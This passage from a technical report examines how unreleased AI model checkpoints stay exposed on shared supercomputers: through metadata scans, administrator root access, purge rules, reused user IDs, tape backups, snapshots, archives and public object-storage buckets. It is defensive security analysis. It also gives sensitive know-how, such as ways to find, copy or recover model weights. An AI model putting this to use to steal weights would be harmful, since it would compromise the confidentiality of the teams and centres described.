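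Suppose someone can search such a database but cannot open Anna's files. They find 1,024 shards of 957 MB in one directory, 980 GB in total. At 14 bytes per parameter, that suggests a model with 70 billion parameters. If the optimizer keeps an extra running average, as in Apertus, the estimate falls to about 54 billion. They can also roughly guess how many GPU workers the run uses from the number of shards. If the directories `step5000` and `step5250` appeared 24 minutes apart, each step takes just under six seconds.

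File and directory names can reveal more than file sizes do. A path containing `chemistry-finetune/release-candidate-2` would suggest both the model's purpose and how close it is to release. This information doesn't let anyone run the model, but a competitor could use it to learn what is coming, and a thief could use it to learn which files to look for. Hiding a checkpoint in a directory with a long random name also doesn't work, because the scanner records the name.

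Job scripts and logs can also reveal how a model is trained. For Apertus, the launch scripts contained the batch-size and learning-rate schedules and how the team divided the model among GPUs. A training log usually records how the model's error falls over time, so it can show how well a run is going. RIKEN R-CCS collects job scripts on Fugaku, along with file sizes, dates and update histories, and may pass this information to contractors that operate the machine. NERSC keeps copies of all job logs and may review them after a failure.

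AIST needs consent to browse data, but may look at file sizes and dates for normal operations. OLCF gives projects with health or arms-export data a restricted filesystem, but still warns their members never to put sensitive information in file names, job names, environment variables or batch scripts. A team with an unreleased model could follow the same rule by using neutral names, although the file sizes would still reveal roughly how large the model is.

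### Why Apertus needed the engineers

The Apertus run shows why a centre cannot simply withdraw staff access while a model trains. The engineers' account describes faults in almost every layer of the Alps system, and its co-authors come from CSCS, NVIDIA and HPE, which built Alps.

Communication between GPUs slowed as the run grew. CSCS and its industry partners found that libfabric, a communication library, was sending certain control messages in the default traffic class, where congestion delayed them. A separate fault in the Linux kernel crashed nodes during long jobs. Kernel developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest kernel validated for Alps still lacked it, so the engineers patched NVIDIA's driver module to work around it. Installing a driver module requires root access, and code inside the kernel can normally reach all the memory that programs on the node use.

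CSCS engineers also wrote a GPU routine for part of the model after the original version stopped the training program from compiling. Coles and colleagues do not report that anyone opened a checkpoint for any of this work. They traced the storage slowdowns, for instance, using application and system measurements.

Other problems are harder to investigate without a checkpoint. At one point, mismatched versions of the network software made restarts from checkpoints slow or unreliable. An engineer needs checkpoint files to reproduce a fault like that, but files of the same size and layout filled with random numbers would often work. A team that prepares such a test checkpoint in advance can get help without sharing the real one. This matters more if a request might leave the centre. CSCS's *User Support Policies*, for example, allow staff to pass difficult problems to outside vendors.

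CSCS also put dashboards around its offices that showed system health and training progress against the project's deadlines, so information about the run reached well beyond the people with root access. This did little harm because the model was open, but the same dashboards would reveal a secret model's training schedule.

### Ways to limit administrators

Lustre can restrict which administrative commands root may run from a group of clients. Vef and Buisson list separate roles, including ones for changing file permissions, reading the changelog, managing encryption, and archiving or restoring files. Without the changelog role, root on a compute node cannot use the changelog to follow new file names across the filesystem. In *Secure Namespace Isolation in Lustre*, Ihara gives root on each tenant's machines only the role for changing permissions.

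These roles do not control ordinary reading. Lustre 2.17 adds a mask that limits root's capabilities, the separate powers that make up root's privileges in Linux. With the right mask, the server should stop root from opening Anna's mode 600 shard directly. But root could still switch to Anna's account, as it can under root squash, and the administrators of the Lustre servers can change the mask.

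Ihara goes further by dividing the work between a system administrator and a security administrator:

1. The system administrator creates the tenant's directory and unlocks the security administrator's account.
2. The security administrator creates an encryption key for the directory and passes it to the tenant's own administrator.
3. The system administrator locks the security administrator's account again.

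In Ihara's demonstration, the system administrator then tries to read an encrypted file as root and gets an error that the required key is not available. Without encryption, the system administrator could read everything, however the centre divided duties among its staff. LUMI splits duties among network, data centre and system administrators, but it does not encrypt files on its filesystem for users, so a system administrator with root access to the storage could presumably still read them.

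LUMI's published measures mention encryption only for data transfers and stored password hashes.

Ihara's scheme also leaves the tenant's administrator with both the key and access to the files, so one person can still read everything in that tenant's directory. On a public supercomputer, the centre's own staff usually run the compute nodes, so they would have root on the machines where the training program decrypts its files.

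The security administrator's account uses time-limited elevation, which gives someone extra privileges only for a particular task. This shortens the period in which a mistake or a stolen password can do damage, but during that period one person can still read whatever the account can reach. The 140 GB of weights for a 70-billion-parameter model would leave CSCS in under five minutes, even at one-hundredth of the speed of the centre's 400-gigabit-per-second external connection.

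A centre could also require a second person to approve root access. None of the centres' policies described here mentions such a rule. If the approval covers a whole session, the administrator can still read everything once the session starts. Approving individual commands is stricter, but it slows down repairs, and the second person has to understand each command. The rule would also have to cover scanners and prologs, or one administrator could add a copy command to a script that already runs as root. LUMI has a formal process for reviewing system changes, which could catch the added command if the process covers such scripts.

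Only two of these measures stop a single administrator from reading everything: two-person approval on every route to root, and encryption with keys that no administrator can obtain alone.

### Whether to trust the staff

The case for accepting staff access is that few people have it and their employers train and supervise them. LUMI gives each person only the rights their tasks require, provides ongoing security training, and is audited against ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. These measures make careless access less likely and are probably enough for an open model like Apertus, whose team depended on the engineers to finish the training run.

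Having few administrators does less to protect a secret model, because one is enough to copy the weights. Honest staff will follow LRZ's requirement to document inspections, but someone stealing a model would not, and audit logs help only if that person cannot alter them. People with administrator access can also include consultants at NERSC, vendor staff at Oak Ridge and contractors in Japan, and an intruder who steals one of their accounts gets the same access.

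Nothing in these policies or in the Apertus paper suggests that staff have misused their access. But the policies do not give the number of people with root access, and LUMI's list of measures does not include background checks. LUMI requires confidentiality agreements from staff who handle personal data, but this requirement may not cover those who handle only model weights. A team with a confidential model would have to settle these points with the centre before saving its first checkpoint there.

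## How purge rules limit or extend exposure on scratch

Most centres automatically delete old scratch files, which they call purging. Once a checkpoint is purged, a forgotten project member or a centre's administrator can no longer open it. Centres purge to free space and keep the filesystem fast, and any gain in secrecy is a side effect. According to CSCS, a Lustre filesystem should ideally stay below 60% full, and above 80% it slows down severely for everyone.

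### How a purge chooses files

Unix keeps three timestamps for each file. The access time (atime) records the last read, and the modification time (mtime) the last change to the contents. The change time (ctime) also moves when someone alters the file's metadata, for example its permissions. A typical purge works like this:

1. A program walks the directory tree and collects each file's path, size, owner and timestamps.
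2. It compares the timestamps that count under the centre's rule with a cutoff, such as 90 days ago.
3. If they are all older than the cutoff, it deletes the file. It leaves the directories in place.

On Oak Ridge's Orion filesystem all three timestamps count, as Frenza, Mohr and colleagues (2026), in *Data Management Practices on Large Multi-Tier Lustre Filesystems*, explain. A file becomes eligible for deletion when

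now − max(atime, mtime, ctime) > 90 days

Orion keeps empty directories because a later job may depend on them. After a purge, anyone who can list Anna's run directory can still see `step5000` and `step5250` and work out how far the run got.

The purge also applies to each file separately. If a colleague regularly evaluates a checkpoint by loading only the 16-bit model file, the purge deletes the unread optimizer file beside it and keeps the file a thief would need to run the model.

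### Limits at different centres

TACC's *Scratch File System Purge Policy* sets the shortest limit in the table below, ten days. Purdue RCAC's *Scratch File Purging* sets a limit of 60 days for most of the university's clusters, and *Perlmutter Scratch* sets one of eight weeks for NERSC's main supercomputer.

| Scratch filesystem | Limit | What restarts the clock | When deletion happens |
|---|---|---|---|
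| Alps, hard disk (Capstor) | 30 days | Reading or writing | Daily |
| Alps, flash (Iopsstor) | 14 days | Reading or writing | Daily |
| Orion | 90 days | Reading, writing or changing metadata | Continuously |
| Perlmutter | 8 weeks | Reading or writing | When the filesystem gets too full |
| Purdue RCAC, most clusters | 60 days | Reading or writing | Regularly |
| TACC | 10 days | Writing, or reading on a compute node | Any time after the limit |
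| LUMI | None | Not applicable | After the project ends |

LUMI has not turned on automatic cleaning. It may do so on scratch if storage runs short, but it promises users at least three months' notice. Until then, the main incentive to delete files is that LUMI charges projects for the storage they use. A checkpoint from the first week of a project can stay on scratch until 90 days after the project ends.

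Published limits don't reliably predict when a file will be deleted. NERSC's eight weeks is a minimum. The purge starts only when Perlmutter passes a set level of usage, stops once usage falls below it, and may use a cutoff longer than eight weeks to spare newer files. University of Virginia Research Computing's *Reinstatement of file purging of personal /scratch files on Afton and Rivanna* (2024) announced that a 90-day purge would resume that September and described it as an established policy, so files had presumably outlived the written limit while the purge was suspended. OLCF grants temporary exemptions on request. Files can also be deleted early, as at CSCS, where staff start removing them by hand, without further notice, when the filesystem is more than 80% full.

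### What restarts the clock

Where purge rules count access time, reading a file postpones its deletion. If Anna's job saves a checkpoint to Capstor on 1 March and nobody touches it, it becomes eligible for deletion on 31 March. If a colleague loads it on 25 March, that date moves to 24 April, or to 23 June under Orion's rule. This applies to any reader, so a thief who copies the files can also postpone their deletion.

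Most systems don't record every read, because each one would require a metadata write. *lustre: llite: fix relatime support* (Simmons, 2023) is a Lustre patch for a common compromise called relatime, in which a read updates the access time only if the stored value is at least a day old or no newer than the file's last change. This shifts a 30-day purge by at most a day. GPFS has used a similar setting by default since version 5.0, according to IBM's *atime values*. Administrators can also turn updates off altogether, but IBM warns that this can cause problems for any policy that depends on access times.

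At TACC, reading a file on a compute node updates its access time, but reading it on a login node does not, which helps TACC distinguish routine copying from production work. Anna could therefore copy a checkpoint out through a login node without delaying its purge.

On Orion, running `chmod 600` on old, world-readable checkpoint shards closes them to other users but also changes their ctime, so Orion keeps them for another 90 days. At Purdue, renaming a file or changing its permissions does not postpone deletion.

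Centres forbid users to refresh timestamps just to keep files. CSCS scans for this, and NERSC suspends people who repeatedly try to get around the purge, sometimes permanently. Purdue may withdraw access from users who "touch" large numbers of files without really using them. CSCS also forbids storing general data in a few hidden system directories that its purge skips. But loading last month's checkpoint to compare it with today's is ordinary work, and it preserves the file just as well as a banned script would. The bans protect disk space, and a team can obey them while keeping an unreleased model on scratch for a year.

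### Oak Ridge's purge engine

Many Lustre sites purge with Robinhood, which also uses its metadata database to schedule deletions (Leibovici, *Taking back control of HPC file systems with Robinhood Policy Engine*, 2015). Oak Ridge needed a system that could handle up to 10 billion files on Orion. George, Brumgard and colleagues found in *PoliMOR* (2023) that Robinhood works best with the whole database in memory, which is practical for millions of files but not for billions. They also could not run it in parallel on several servers.

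They wrote a replacement, PoliMOR, made up of small programs called agents that pass messages through queues:

- Scan agents walk the directories and send out each file's path, size, timestamps, owner and group.
- Policy agents check these details against the rules and request deletion where a file matches.
- Purge agents examine the file again and delete it if it is still eligible.

Oak Ridge can speed up any stage by adding agents of that type. *PoliMOR* (Brumgard, 2024), a later talk on the system, reports that five scan agents and ten policy agents processed 3.62 billion files in 92 hours while walking the entire filesystem. At that pace, a file that reaches the limit just after a scan agent has passed could wait nearly four more days for the next scan.

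PoliMOR keeps file metadata only briefly, in memory, in queues that hold about 10,000 messages each and discard old ones. Robinhood would give an intruder a permanent index of checkpoint names and sizes to search, but PoliMOR does not. NERSC writes lists of purge candidates and deleted files into each user's scratch directory and exempts those lists from purging. The lists show users what they have lost, but they also preserve the names of deleted checkpoints.

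The second check before deletion has caused problems. Scan agents use a "lazy stat", a metadata query that puts less load on the filesystem but may return slightly outdated values, while purge agents use a full stat. Lustre also stores timestamps with the pieces of a file on its object storage servers, so it has to keep more than one copy consistent. If the two queries return different times, the purge agent does not delete the file.

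Oak Ridge's engineers expected such mismatches to be rare, but Frenza and colleagues report that they happen more often. A main cause is restriping, which rewrites a file's data across a different set of storage targets and leaves inconsistent ctime information. The engineers have also seen mismatched access and modification times on old files that nobody had restriped. As a result, files well past 90 days can remain in place. Later passes remove some of them, and Oak Ridge runs a second copy of PoliMOR that sweeps the same project several times to catch more.

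Orion's default layout puts most of a large shard on hard disk, but OLCF warns that users who set the striping by hand without naming the hard-disk pool get the flash tier instead. A training team could make this mistake while tuning its checkpoint storage. When the flash tier is more than 85% full, staff look for the projects responsible. They restripe those projects' files that are less than 90 days old, and for older files they check for exemptions before purging by hand. Restriping the team's misplaced shards to hard disk could then delay their deletion. Oak Ridge plans to switch the scan agents to a standard stat and to have its restriping script restore the old timestamps.

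### An illustration with Apertus figures

For a large training run, the storage quota usually forces deletion long before the purge does. For example, by Coles and colleagues' figures, the Apertus run saved a checkpoint about every 24 minutes at full scale. This illustrates how quickly checkpoints can accumulate, but it is not a record of what the team kept.

The table applies this pace to four filesystems, assuming a round 1 TB per checkpoint and no deletions by the team.

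| Filesystem | Purge limit | Checkpoints saved within the limit | Standard quota | Time to fill the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, hard disk | 30 days | About 1,800 | 150 TB per user | 59 hours |
| Orion, shared project area | 90 days | About 5,500 | 50 TB | 20 hours |
| Perlmutter | 8 weeks | About 3,400 | 20 TB per user | 8 hours |
| LUMI, project scratch | None | No limit | 50 TB per project | 20 hours |

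With the larger checkpoints that Apertus's optimizer probably produced, the Alps quota would fill in about 47 hours. The quota is soft, so users can exceed it for two weeks before the system blocks further writes. Even a team that used the whole grace period would have to stop writing after about 16 days, with roughly 1,000 checkpoints on disk and the first purge still two weeks away.

The flash tier on Alps, Iopsstor, may work differently. Sample quota output in CSCS's documentation shows a 150 TB limit on Capstor but none on Iopsstor. If Iopsstor has no limit, the 14-day purge would be the first rule to take effect, after about 850 checkpoints. That many checkpoints would fill a sixth of the 5 PB tier, so staff would probably step in sooner.

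A team in this position deletes most of its checkpoints within days and keeps a few, perhaps one a day or those that score best in evaluations. This greatly reduces the number of files on scratch but protects the model from theft much less, since a thief needs only one good checkpoint. The purge is least likely to delete the checkpoints worth stealing, because colleagues keep loading them.

### Copies that outlast the purge

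The purge also gives teams a reason to copy their best checkpoints elsewhere. CSCS tells users to move important data to Store, which has no automatic cleanup. Moving a checkpoint there from one person's scratch directory can let the whole project read it. NERSC recommends its Community filesystem or its tape archive for anything that must outlast the purge period. LUMI suggests its object storage, which costs a quarter as much per terabyte as scratch.

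At Oak Ridge, most projects can use an archive called Kronos, with a standard quota of 200 TB. Projects under export control have no archive there, so an off-site copy is the only backup option left to them under OLCF's documentation. The purge can therefore lead these teams to move sensitive data outside the centre.

A copy may not keep the original's permissions. OLCF warns that files sent through Globus arrive with mode `rw-r--r--`, even if the original was private. Other users can read the new copy unless it is in a directory closed to them, and purging the original from scratch does not change this.

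### After the project ends

When a project ends, its files usually stay for a while so that the researchers can retrieve them. The period depends on the storage area:

| Storage | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|
| LUMI project areas | Members keep access for 90 days, then LUMI deletes the data |
| Alps Store | CSCS keeps the data for three months |
| Orion work areas | The normal purge continues |
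| OLCF areas without a purge | OLCF keeps the data for 90 days and may then delete it |
| Perlmutter scratch | NERSC may delete files one week after deactivating the user's account |
| NERSC Community filesystem | NERSC keeps the data on disk or tape for one year after deactivating the account |
| NERSC tape archive | NERSC has no plans to delete anything |

Several of these periods set when a centre may start deleting data, and the actual deletion can come later. NERSC has never deleted files from its tape archive for lack of space, so a checkpoint of an abandoned, unpublished model could still be there after everyone has forgotten it. A team that wants its weights deleted has to remove them from each storage area itself while it still has access.

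### Old files and reused user numbers

Filesystems record owners as numbers, so files that outlive an account can end up with a new owner. Suppose Anna leaves and the centre deletes her account, but her checkpoints remain under user number 1001. If the centre later gives that number to a new user, Ben, the filesystem treats him as the owner of Anna's files. Mode 600 on the shards and mode 700 on the directory do not stop him, because both give the owner access. Reusing a project's group number has the same effect on files that are open to the group. Access control lists on Lustre store numbers too, so Ben could also inherit permissions that other people once gave Anna.

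If a former user's ID number is given to someone new, that person becomes the owner of any files left under it. STIG Viewer's *All TOSS local files and directories must have a valid owner* (2026) lists this risk in a US government security guide for TOSS, the operating system three national laboratories use on their supercomputers. The matching rule for Red Hat Enterprise Linux, in STIG Viewer's *All RHEL 9 local files and directories must have a valid owner* (2024), includes a command that finds files without a valid owner. The command searches only local filesystems, so it skips a parallel filesystem mounted over the network, where the checkpoints would be. It also has to run before the ID number is reassigned, because afterwards those files appear to have a valid owner.

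Some centres reuse user ID numbers. Kainz, in *sacct show wrong data, Re-Using uid*, describes a cluster at Graz University of Technology where staff removed an expired user and gave the same number to a new one. The scheduler then listed the old user's computing time under the new user's name. Kainz reported an accounting problem and did not mention exposed files, but a filesystem would likewise show the new user as the owner of any files the old user left behind.

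Oracle's *User Deletion Practices* tells administrators never to reuse a user number and to delete or reassign everything the old account owned. *Removing Users from HPCF*, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describes a routine that gives a departing user's files in group storage to the project's leader. A new user who received the old number would then inherit nothing from those directories, but the centre never deletes the files, so a checkpoint among them would stay there until the leader removed it. A working purge reduces the risk of inheritance on scratch, because it usually clears old files before a centre reuses a number.

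### Deleted but not erased

Deleting a file removes its name and frees its storage blocks for reuse, but normally leaves their contents on disk. *How ONTAP Handles Data Deletion and Ensures Data is Not Recoverable* explains that deleted data on NetApp's storage systems stays until new data overwrites it. Lustre and GPFS also free blocks without wiping them first. A purge therefore does not meet the definition of sanitization in NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which requires making the data infeasible to recover for a given level of effort.

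Ordinary users can't read released blocks through the filesystem. Someone would need root access to a storage server or possession of the disks. In a support note it has since marked obsolete, IBM explains that on a different system, IBM i, no user can get back to a destroyed file's storage, but the data may still be on a drive that someone removes. A single drive from a large Lustre system would probably yield only fragments of many shards. On a busy scratch filesystem, new checkpoints may also overwrite old blocks within days, though nothing guarantees it.

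GPFS offers a stronger form of deletion for encrypted files, which IBM's *Secure deletion* describes. Each file has its own key, which GPFS encrypts with a master key. After users delete the unwanted files, an administrator creates a new master key and re-encrypts the remaining files' keys with it. The administrator then destroys the old master key and clears cached copies from every node that has used it. Only the old master key could decrypt the deleted files' keys, so nobody can decrypt the files' blocks, even from a stolen disk. This works only for checkpoints that were encrypted when the training program wrote them.

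## Backups, snapshots, tape archives and other copies

Deleting a checkpoint from the live filesystem does not delete the copies that the centre or the training team has made elsewhere. There are four kinds of copy, and different people can read each kind.

| Kind of copy | Who makes it | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|
| Tape backup | The centre's software, automatically | Staff, who restore files when users ask |
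| Snapshot (a read-only view of a filesystem as it was at one moment) | The storage system, on a schedule | Often any user whom the permissions allowed in at that moment |
| Archive | A user, who copies files into it | Whoever the user's or project's settings allow |
| Object storage (files that programs fetch over the web) | A user | The whole project, or anyone on the internet |

Scratch filesystems usually have neither automatic backups nor snapshots, and CSCS, OLCF and LUMI do not back theirs up. Checkpoints on scratch are therefore most likely to exist in several places when a team has copied them elsewhere for safety.

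### One checkpoint in the Alps project store

Suppose Anna copies `step5000` from her scratch directory on Alps to Store, the project space, on a Monday. According to CSCS, the following then happens:

1. A backup process looks for new and modified files every 24 hours. By Tuesday it finds the 1,024 shards and copies them to tape.
2. If a shard changes later, the next pass copies the new version. The tapes hold up to three versions of each file.
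3. To get a file back, a user opens a service-desk ticket with the full path and a date. Staff restore the most recent backup from before that date.

A finished checkpoint rarely changes, so it normally has one version on tape. A file that the training program keeps overwriting, such as `latest.pt`, would have three versions, each from a different day. If the team found that its model had memorised private data and overwrote the file with retrained weights, the old weights would stay on tape until three newer versions had replaced them.

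CSCS does not say how long it keeps tape copies after a user deletes the original. The example path in its restore instructions is on scratch, even though scratch has no backup, so a team that needs to know whether a copy exists should ask CSCS.

Other centres copy less data. The *Storage overview* from UL HPC, at the University of Luxembourg, describes a weekly backup that covers only the `backup` subdirectory of each project directory on the cluster. Anna could keep a checkpoint out of that backup by saving it elsewhere in the project directory.

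### What a restore does to permissions

Many research centres use IBM Storage Protect (formerly Tivoli Storage Manager) for backups. IBM's *UNIX and Linux client root and authorized user tasks* says that when root restores a file, the file keeps its permissions and owner, even in a new location. If staff, as root, restored a shard that Anna had set to mode 600 into a colleague's directory, Anna would still own it and the colleague could not read it.

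Access control lists are less certain. By default the software saves them, but IBM's *Skipacl*, which documents version 7.1, describes an option to leave them out. This can give people access they never had. Suppose Anna has closed a shard to her project and given only Ravi read access:

| | Before the backup | After a restore without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ravi | Can read | Cannot read, unless he is in the group |
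| Group (bigmodel) | Cannot read | Can read |
| Mode bits | 640 | 640 |

The middle digit of a file's mode shows the mask while the file has an access control list, but the owning group's permission once the list is gone. Restoring a shard from a backup that saved only the mode bits would therefore give everyone in the bigmodel group access to it.

Restoring a file can also undo a correction made after the copy. If Anna removes Ravi's entry on Wednesday and on Friday asks for Tuesday's version, his entry should come back with the file.

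Aqua Security's *CVE-2013-6335* describes older versions of IBM's backup software that did not preserve file permissions across backup and restore, which let local users bypass access restrictions. IBM also found that access control lists could be lost when a user archived files through a symbolic link between two types of filesystem, such as GPFS and EXT3, and then retrieved them.

Error messages are also an unreliable guide to whether a restored file has kept its access control list (ACL). In *TSM errors restoring files with ACL's*, a March 2021 message, Buzzard reports "permission denied" errors while restoring GPFS files at the University of Strathclyde, although the ACLs had been restored as far as Buzzard could tell. A centre has to restore a test file and print its ACL to find out whether its own setup restores them.

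### Who can restore a file, and where to

IBM's software registers each client under a node name with a password. Root can restore files, and so can any "authorized user", meaning anyone who knows the password or can read and write the file that stores it. If an authorized user restores a file to a different location, the copy keeps its old permissions but the user becomes its owner. Mode 600 on Anna's file would then let that user read the copy and block everyone else.

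A centre that backs up a whole filesystem would normally let only root read this password. But IBM explains how to share a password among ordinary users by creating a Unix group that can read and change the stored copy. Membership of that group would then determine who could restore checkpoints, regardless of who belonged to bigmodel.

Users can also give other nodes access to their backups. The command described in IBM's *Set Access* accepts an asterisk for both the files and the nodes, so one line can give every node access to everything a user owns in the backup. The backup service stores this permission, so `getfacl` on the live file would not show it and `chmod 600` would not revoke it.

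IBM defines two levels of authority for backup administrators. Someone with "client access" to a node can restore its files only to the system they came from, while someone with "client owner" authority can restore them to another machine. A centre could give its help desk only client access, but an administrator with system privilege can do anything.

A person with restore rights does not need to know a file's name to find it. The University of Kassel's *Operation of the backup software* gives a command that lists overwritten and deleted files still held in the backup, so the names of checkpoints that Anna deleted months ago could still appear in that list.

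Most supercomputer users have to ask staff to restore files from backup. LRZ's *Backup and Archive on SuperMUC-NG* says users cannot access its tape backups directly "due to security reasons", so the service desk is part of the access control. CSCS asks for a path and a date. Its instructions do not mention checking that the requester is allowed to read the file, although staff may well do so. The safest way to handle such a request is to restore the file to its original location with its original owner, because the requester then still needs permission to open it.

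### The Kyoto University loss

Backup software has to read every file it copies, and it often has permission to delete files too. In December 2021, backup software deleted research data at Kyoto University.

Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) gives the final loss as about 77 TB, in roughly 34 million files belonging to 14 groups. The university had first feared a loss of nearly 100 TB. It could not restore the files of four groups from backup. The deletions began at 17:32 on 14 December and stopped at 12:43 on 16 December.

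The Stack translated parts of a letter in which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), the supplier, explained the cause. The backup script included a command to delete its own log files more than ten days old. HPE revised the script, renaming the variable that specified which directory to search, and installed the new version over the old one while the old one was still running. The shell began reading the new version partway through, when the renamed variable had no value, so the command deleted old files in `/LARGE0`, a filesystem of users' data, instead of old logs.

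The incident destroyed files, but neither the university nor HPE reported that anyone had read them. Still, a script that can delete the data of 14 groups has access far beyond any one project. If someone had added a line that copied checkpoints, the file permissions would probably not have stopped it.

Kyoto's backup periodically synchronised `/LARGE0` with a second set of disks. Before the repair, it removed a file from the second set once the user had deleted the original. Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* says the system now keeps such files for about a week. The university also replaced the faulty part of the script with a method that deletes nothing.

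### Where the key to an encrypted tape is

A tape cartridge is small and may leave the building. Even the 800 GB cartridges of LTO-4, an old tape generation, would hold the 140 GB of weights of a 70-billion-parameter model several times over. Tape drives can encrypt data as they write it, and IBM's *About encryption keys* describes two places where the key can be:

- If the backup software manages encryption, it uses a separate key for each cartridge and keeps the keys in its own database. The cartridge holds no key.
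- If a separate key server manages encryption, it encrypts the cartridge's key with a public key and stores the result on the cartridge itself. Only someone with the matching private key can recover it. The server can also add a second copy for an outside partner, who can then read the tape.

In both cases, someone who steals only the cartridge can't read the data. But with the first method, the database becomes as sensitive as the tapes. In a note on LTO-4 drives, IBM warns customers to guard backups of that database because they contain the keys. This method does not encrypt those backups, so a thief who took one along with the right cartridge could read the checkpoint.

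When a file is restored from an encrypted tape, the server passes the key to the drive, which decrypts the data, and the requester gets an ordinary file. Tape encryption therefore protects Anna's checkpoint if a tape is lost or stolen, but not against a backup administrator or someone who persuades the service desk to restore it. By default, the software in IBM's note does not manage keys, and the tapes are encrypted only if the centre has set up another method.

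### Snapshots that keep old permissions

Users can often open snapshots without filing a support ticket. Lucia, a Belgian supercomputer with GPFS storage, snapshots its home and project areas around midnight and keeps each snapshot for seven days, according to Cenaero's *Storage*. Users can open the snapshots by typing the name of the `.snapshots` directory, which does not appear even in a full listing.

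A GPFS snapshot preserves each file's permissions from the time of the snapshot. Suppose Anna's shards have mode 640 on Monday, so everyone in the bigmodel group can read them. On Tuesday morning she runs `chmod 600`, which stops them reading the live files. Monday night's snapshot still has the shards at 640, and her colleagues can copy them from there until the following Monday. Anna cannot change the permissions in the snapshot because snapshots are read-only.

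Closing a directory above the files may not help either. Lucia offers the same snapshot under several paths:

- `/gpfs/projects/company/bigmodel/.snapshots/...` first passes through the live project directory, with its current permissions.
- `/gpfs/projects/.snapshots/...` branches off higher up and then passes through the project directory as it was on Monday.

If Anna restricts access to a directory on Tuesday, a colleague could still read the files through the earlier snapshot. Removing the colleague from the project group prevents this, because the snapshot stores only the group's number and the system checks it against the user's current groups. For a week after a mistake, changing the group's membership is therefore more effective than changing the file permissions.

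Many centres take snapshots only of home directories, which are too small for a 70-billion-parameter model but can hold an 8-billion-parameter one, whose 16-bit weights take 16 GB. On Alps, home directories hold 50 GB, and CSCS keeps daily snapshots of them for seven days. OLCF keeps hourly copies of home directories for a day and daily copies for a week, and also keeps weekly copies.

Some systems take snapshots of scratch too. *File Recovery*, a user guide to a GPFS system, shows four weekly snapshots of scratch from January and February 2025. On such a system, users can still copy a checkpoint from a snapshot after a purge removes it from the live directory.

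### How long the copies last

Tape can keep a file much longer. Under the *Backup policy* from the Zeuthen site of DESY, a German research centre, the backup for Unix filesystems holds up to 20 versions of a file that still exists. After a user deletes the file, the last version stays for 365 days and the others for 90. A checkpoint that never changed has only one version, so it would remain for a year.

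| Storage | Copy that remains | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Lucia, project space | Snapshot | 7 days |
| Lucia, project space | Tape at a remote site | 30 days |
| Kyoto, backed-up disks | One earlier generation on disk | About a week |
| Luxembourg, central storage | Monthly snapshots | 12 months |
| DESY, Unix filesystems | Last version in the backup | 365 days |

At Luxembourg, users can open only a few selected snapshots, but staff could restore the rest of the year's copies.

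These periods matter most when a team must delete a checkpoint, for example because the training data included something it had no right to use. If the team had promised to destroy the weights that same day, deleting the files would not be enough to keep the promise at any centre in the table.

### Archives that users fill themselves

An archive holds what a user deliberately puts there, usually for years. Oak Ridge's Kronos looks like an ordinary directory tree on GPFS disks, and the system copies its contents to tape automatically. Each project has three areas:

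| Area on Kronos | Intended readers | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| A directory for each user | That user | 700, which the user can change |
| `proj-shared` | The project | 770 in one OLCF table, 755 in another |
| `world-shared` | Any OLCF user | 775 |

If `proj-shared` has mode 755 and the directories above it are open, outsiders can read any file in it with mode 644. Files sent through Globus arrive with that mode, so Anna should check the directory with `ls -ld` before she copies a checkpoint there. Her own directory is safer, unless she has opened it to share something else.

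Oak Ridge mounts Kronos on data transfer nodes but, unlike Orion, not on compute nodes, so someone who becomes root on a compute node does not get direct access to the archive. But a project's standard quota on Kronos has room for about 200 full checkpoints, and there is no purge to remove them.

Before Kronos, Oak Ridge used HPSS, a tape archive system that several large centres run. OLCF shut it down on 31 January 2025 and can no longer retrieve what users left on it. OLCF's notice does not say what happened to the tapes. MPCDF still runs HPSS. Its *Backup & Archive Systems for any Max Planck Institute* says the centre keeps two copies of each archived file, on separate tapes in separate buildings, so if the file is an unreleased model, both copies have to be accounted for. The oldest files in the archive date from the 1980s.

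LRZ users archive files with IBM's backup program. An authorized user can archive any file they can read, even if someone else owns it, and becomes the owner of any file they retrieve. LRZ keeps archived data for ten years unless the customer arranges otherwise, following German guidelines on good scientific practice. A student with the node's password and one semester's access to bigmodel could therefore leave a copy that outlasts the project by years. Retrieval may be slow, since LRZ's *SuperMUC-NG Archive Usage (TSM-based)* mentions 15 tape drives and waits of several hours.

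Some GPFS centres also move files to tape without making a separate archive copy. Slides from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre (2023) show a tape tier that serves both backups and GPFS. In such a setup, the software moves a file's contents to tape but leaves its name and permissions in the directory tree, and fetches the contents when someone opens the file. The permission checks still apply, so the same users can read an old checkpoint on tape as on disk.

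### LUMI's object store

LUMI's object store, LUMI-O, keeps files as objects in containers called buckets. Each project gets 150 TB by default, enough for about 150 full checkpoints. According to LUMI, users can reach the service without connecting to the supercomputer.

The default configuration does include a public destination. LUMI's *Managing data* explains that the setup module creates two for rclone, a common copying program. For project 465000001, Anna would back up her checkpoint with:

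`rclone copy step5000 lumi-465000001-private:backup/step5000`

If she types `public` instead of `private`, the same command succeeds and lets anyone on the internet read every shard, even without a LUMI account. Both names lead to the same storage, and the only difference is that `public` adds a public-read permission to whatever it uploads. LUMI warns users to be careful with it.

If the bucket is public, anyone can list its contents. If Anna created the bucket as private and only uploaded the shards through the public name, outsiders cannot list them but can download any object whose name they guess. The web address consists of the project number, the bucket and the object name, and PyTorch's shard names follow a fixed pattern.

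Even a private bucket on LUMI-O is more open than a mode 600 file on scratch. According to LUMI's *Sharing access to data*, all members of the project can read and change its contents. Access control lists on LUMI-O can only add readers. Bucket policies can also restrict access, but LUMI's examples identify projects and network addresses, not individual people. A small group within bigmodel that wanted to keep its checkpoints private would need its own LUMI project or would have to encrypt the checkpoints before uploading them.

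Anna can share a single shard with Ravi through a presigned URL, a link that works for a set time, such as an hour. Anyone who has the link can use it until it expires. If she instead grants read access to Ravi's whole project and later sets the bucket back to private, the grant remains, much as his entry remained after `chmod 600` on Lustre, and she has to revoke it with a separate command.

LUMI advises users to test the result after every change. The command `s3cmd info` prints `ACL: *anon*: READ` for anything public. Trying to download a shard without logging in is a more direct check.

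## Encrypting checkpoints

A checkpoint travels from the training program through the compute node's kernel and across the network to a storage server, which writes it to a drive. The weights are readable at every point on this path before the one where they are encrypted. A self-encrypting drive therefore protects only against someone who removes the drive, while a training program that encrypts its own shards hides the weights from the whole storage system.

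### Drives and storage servers

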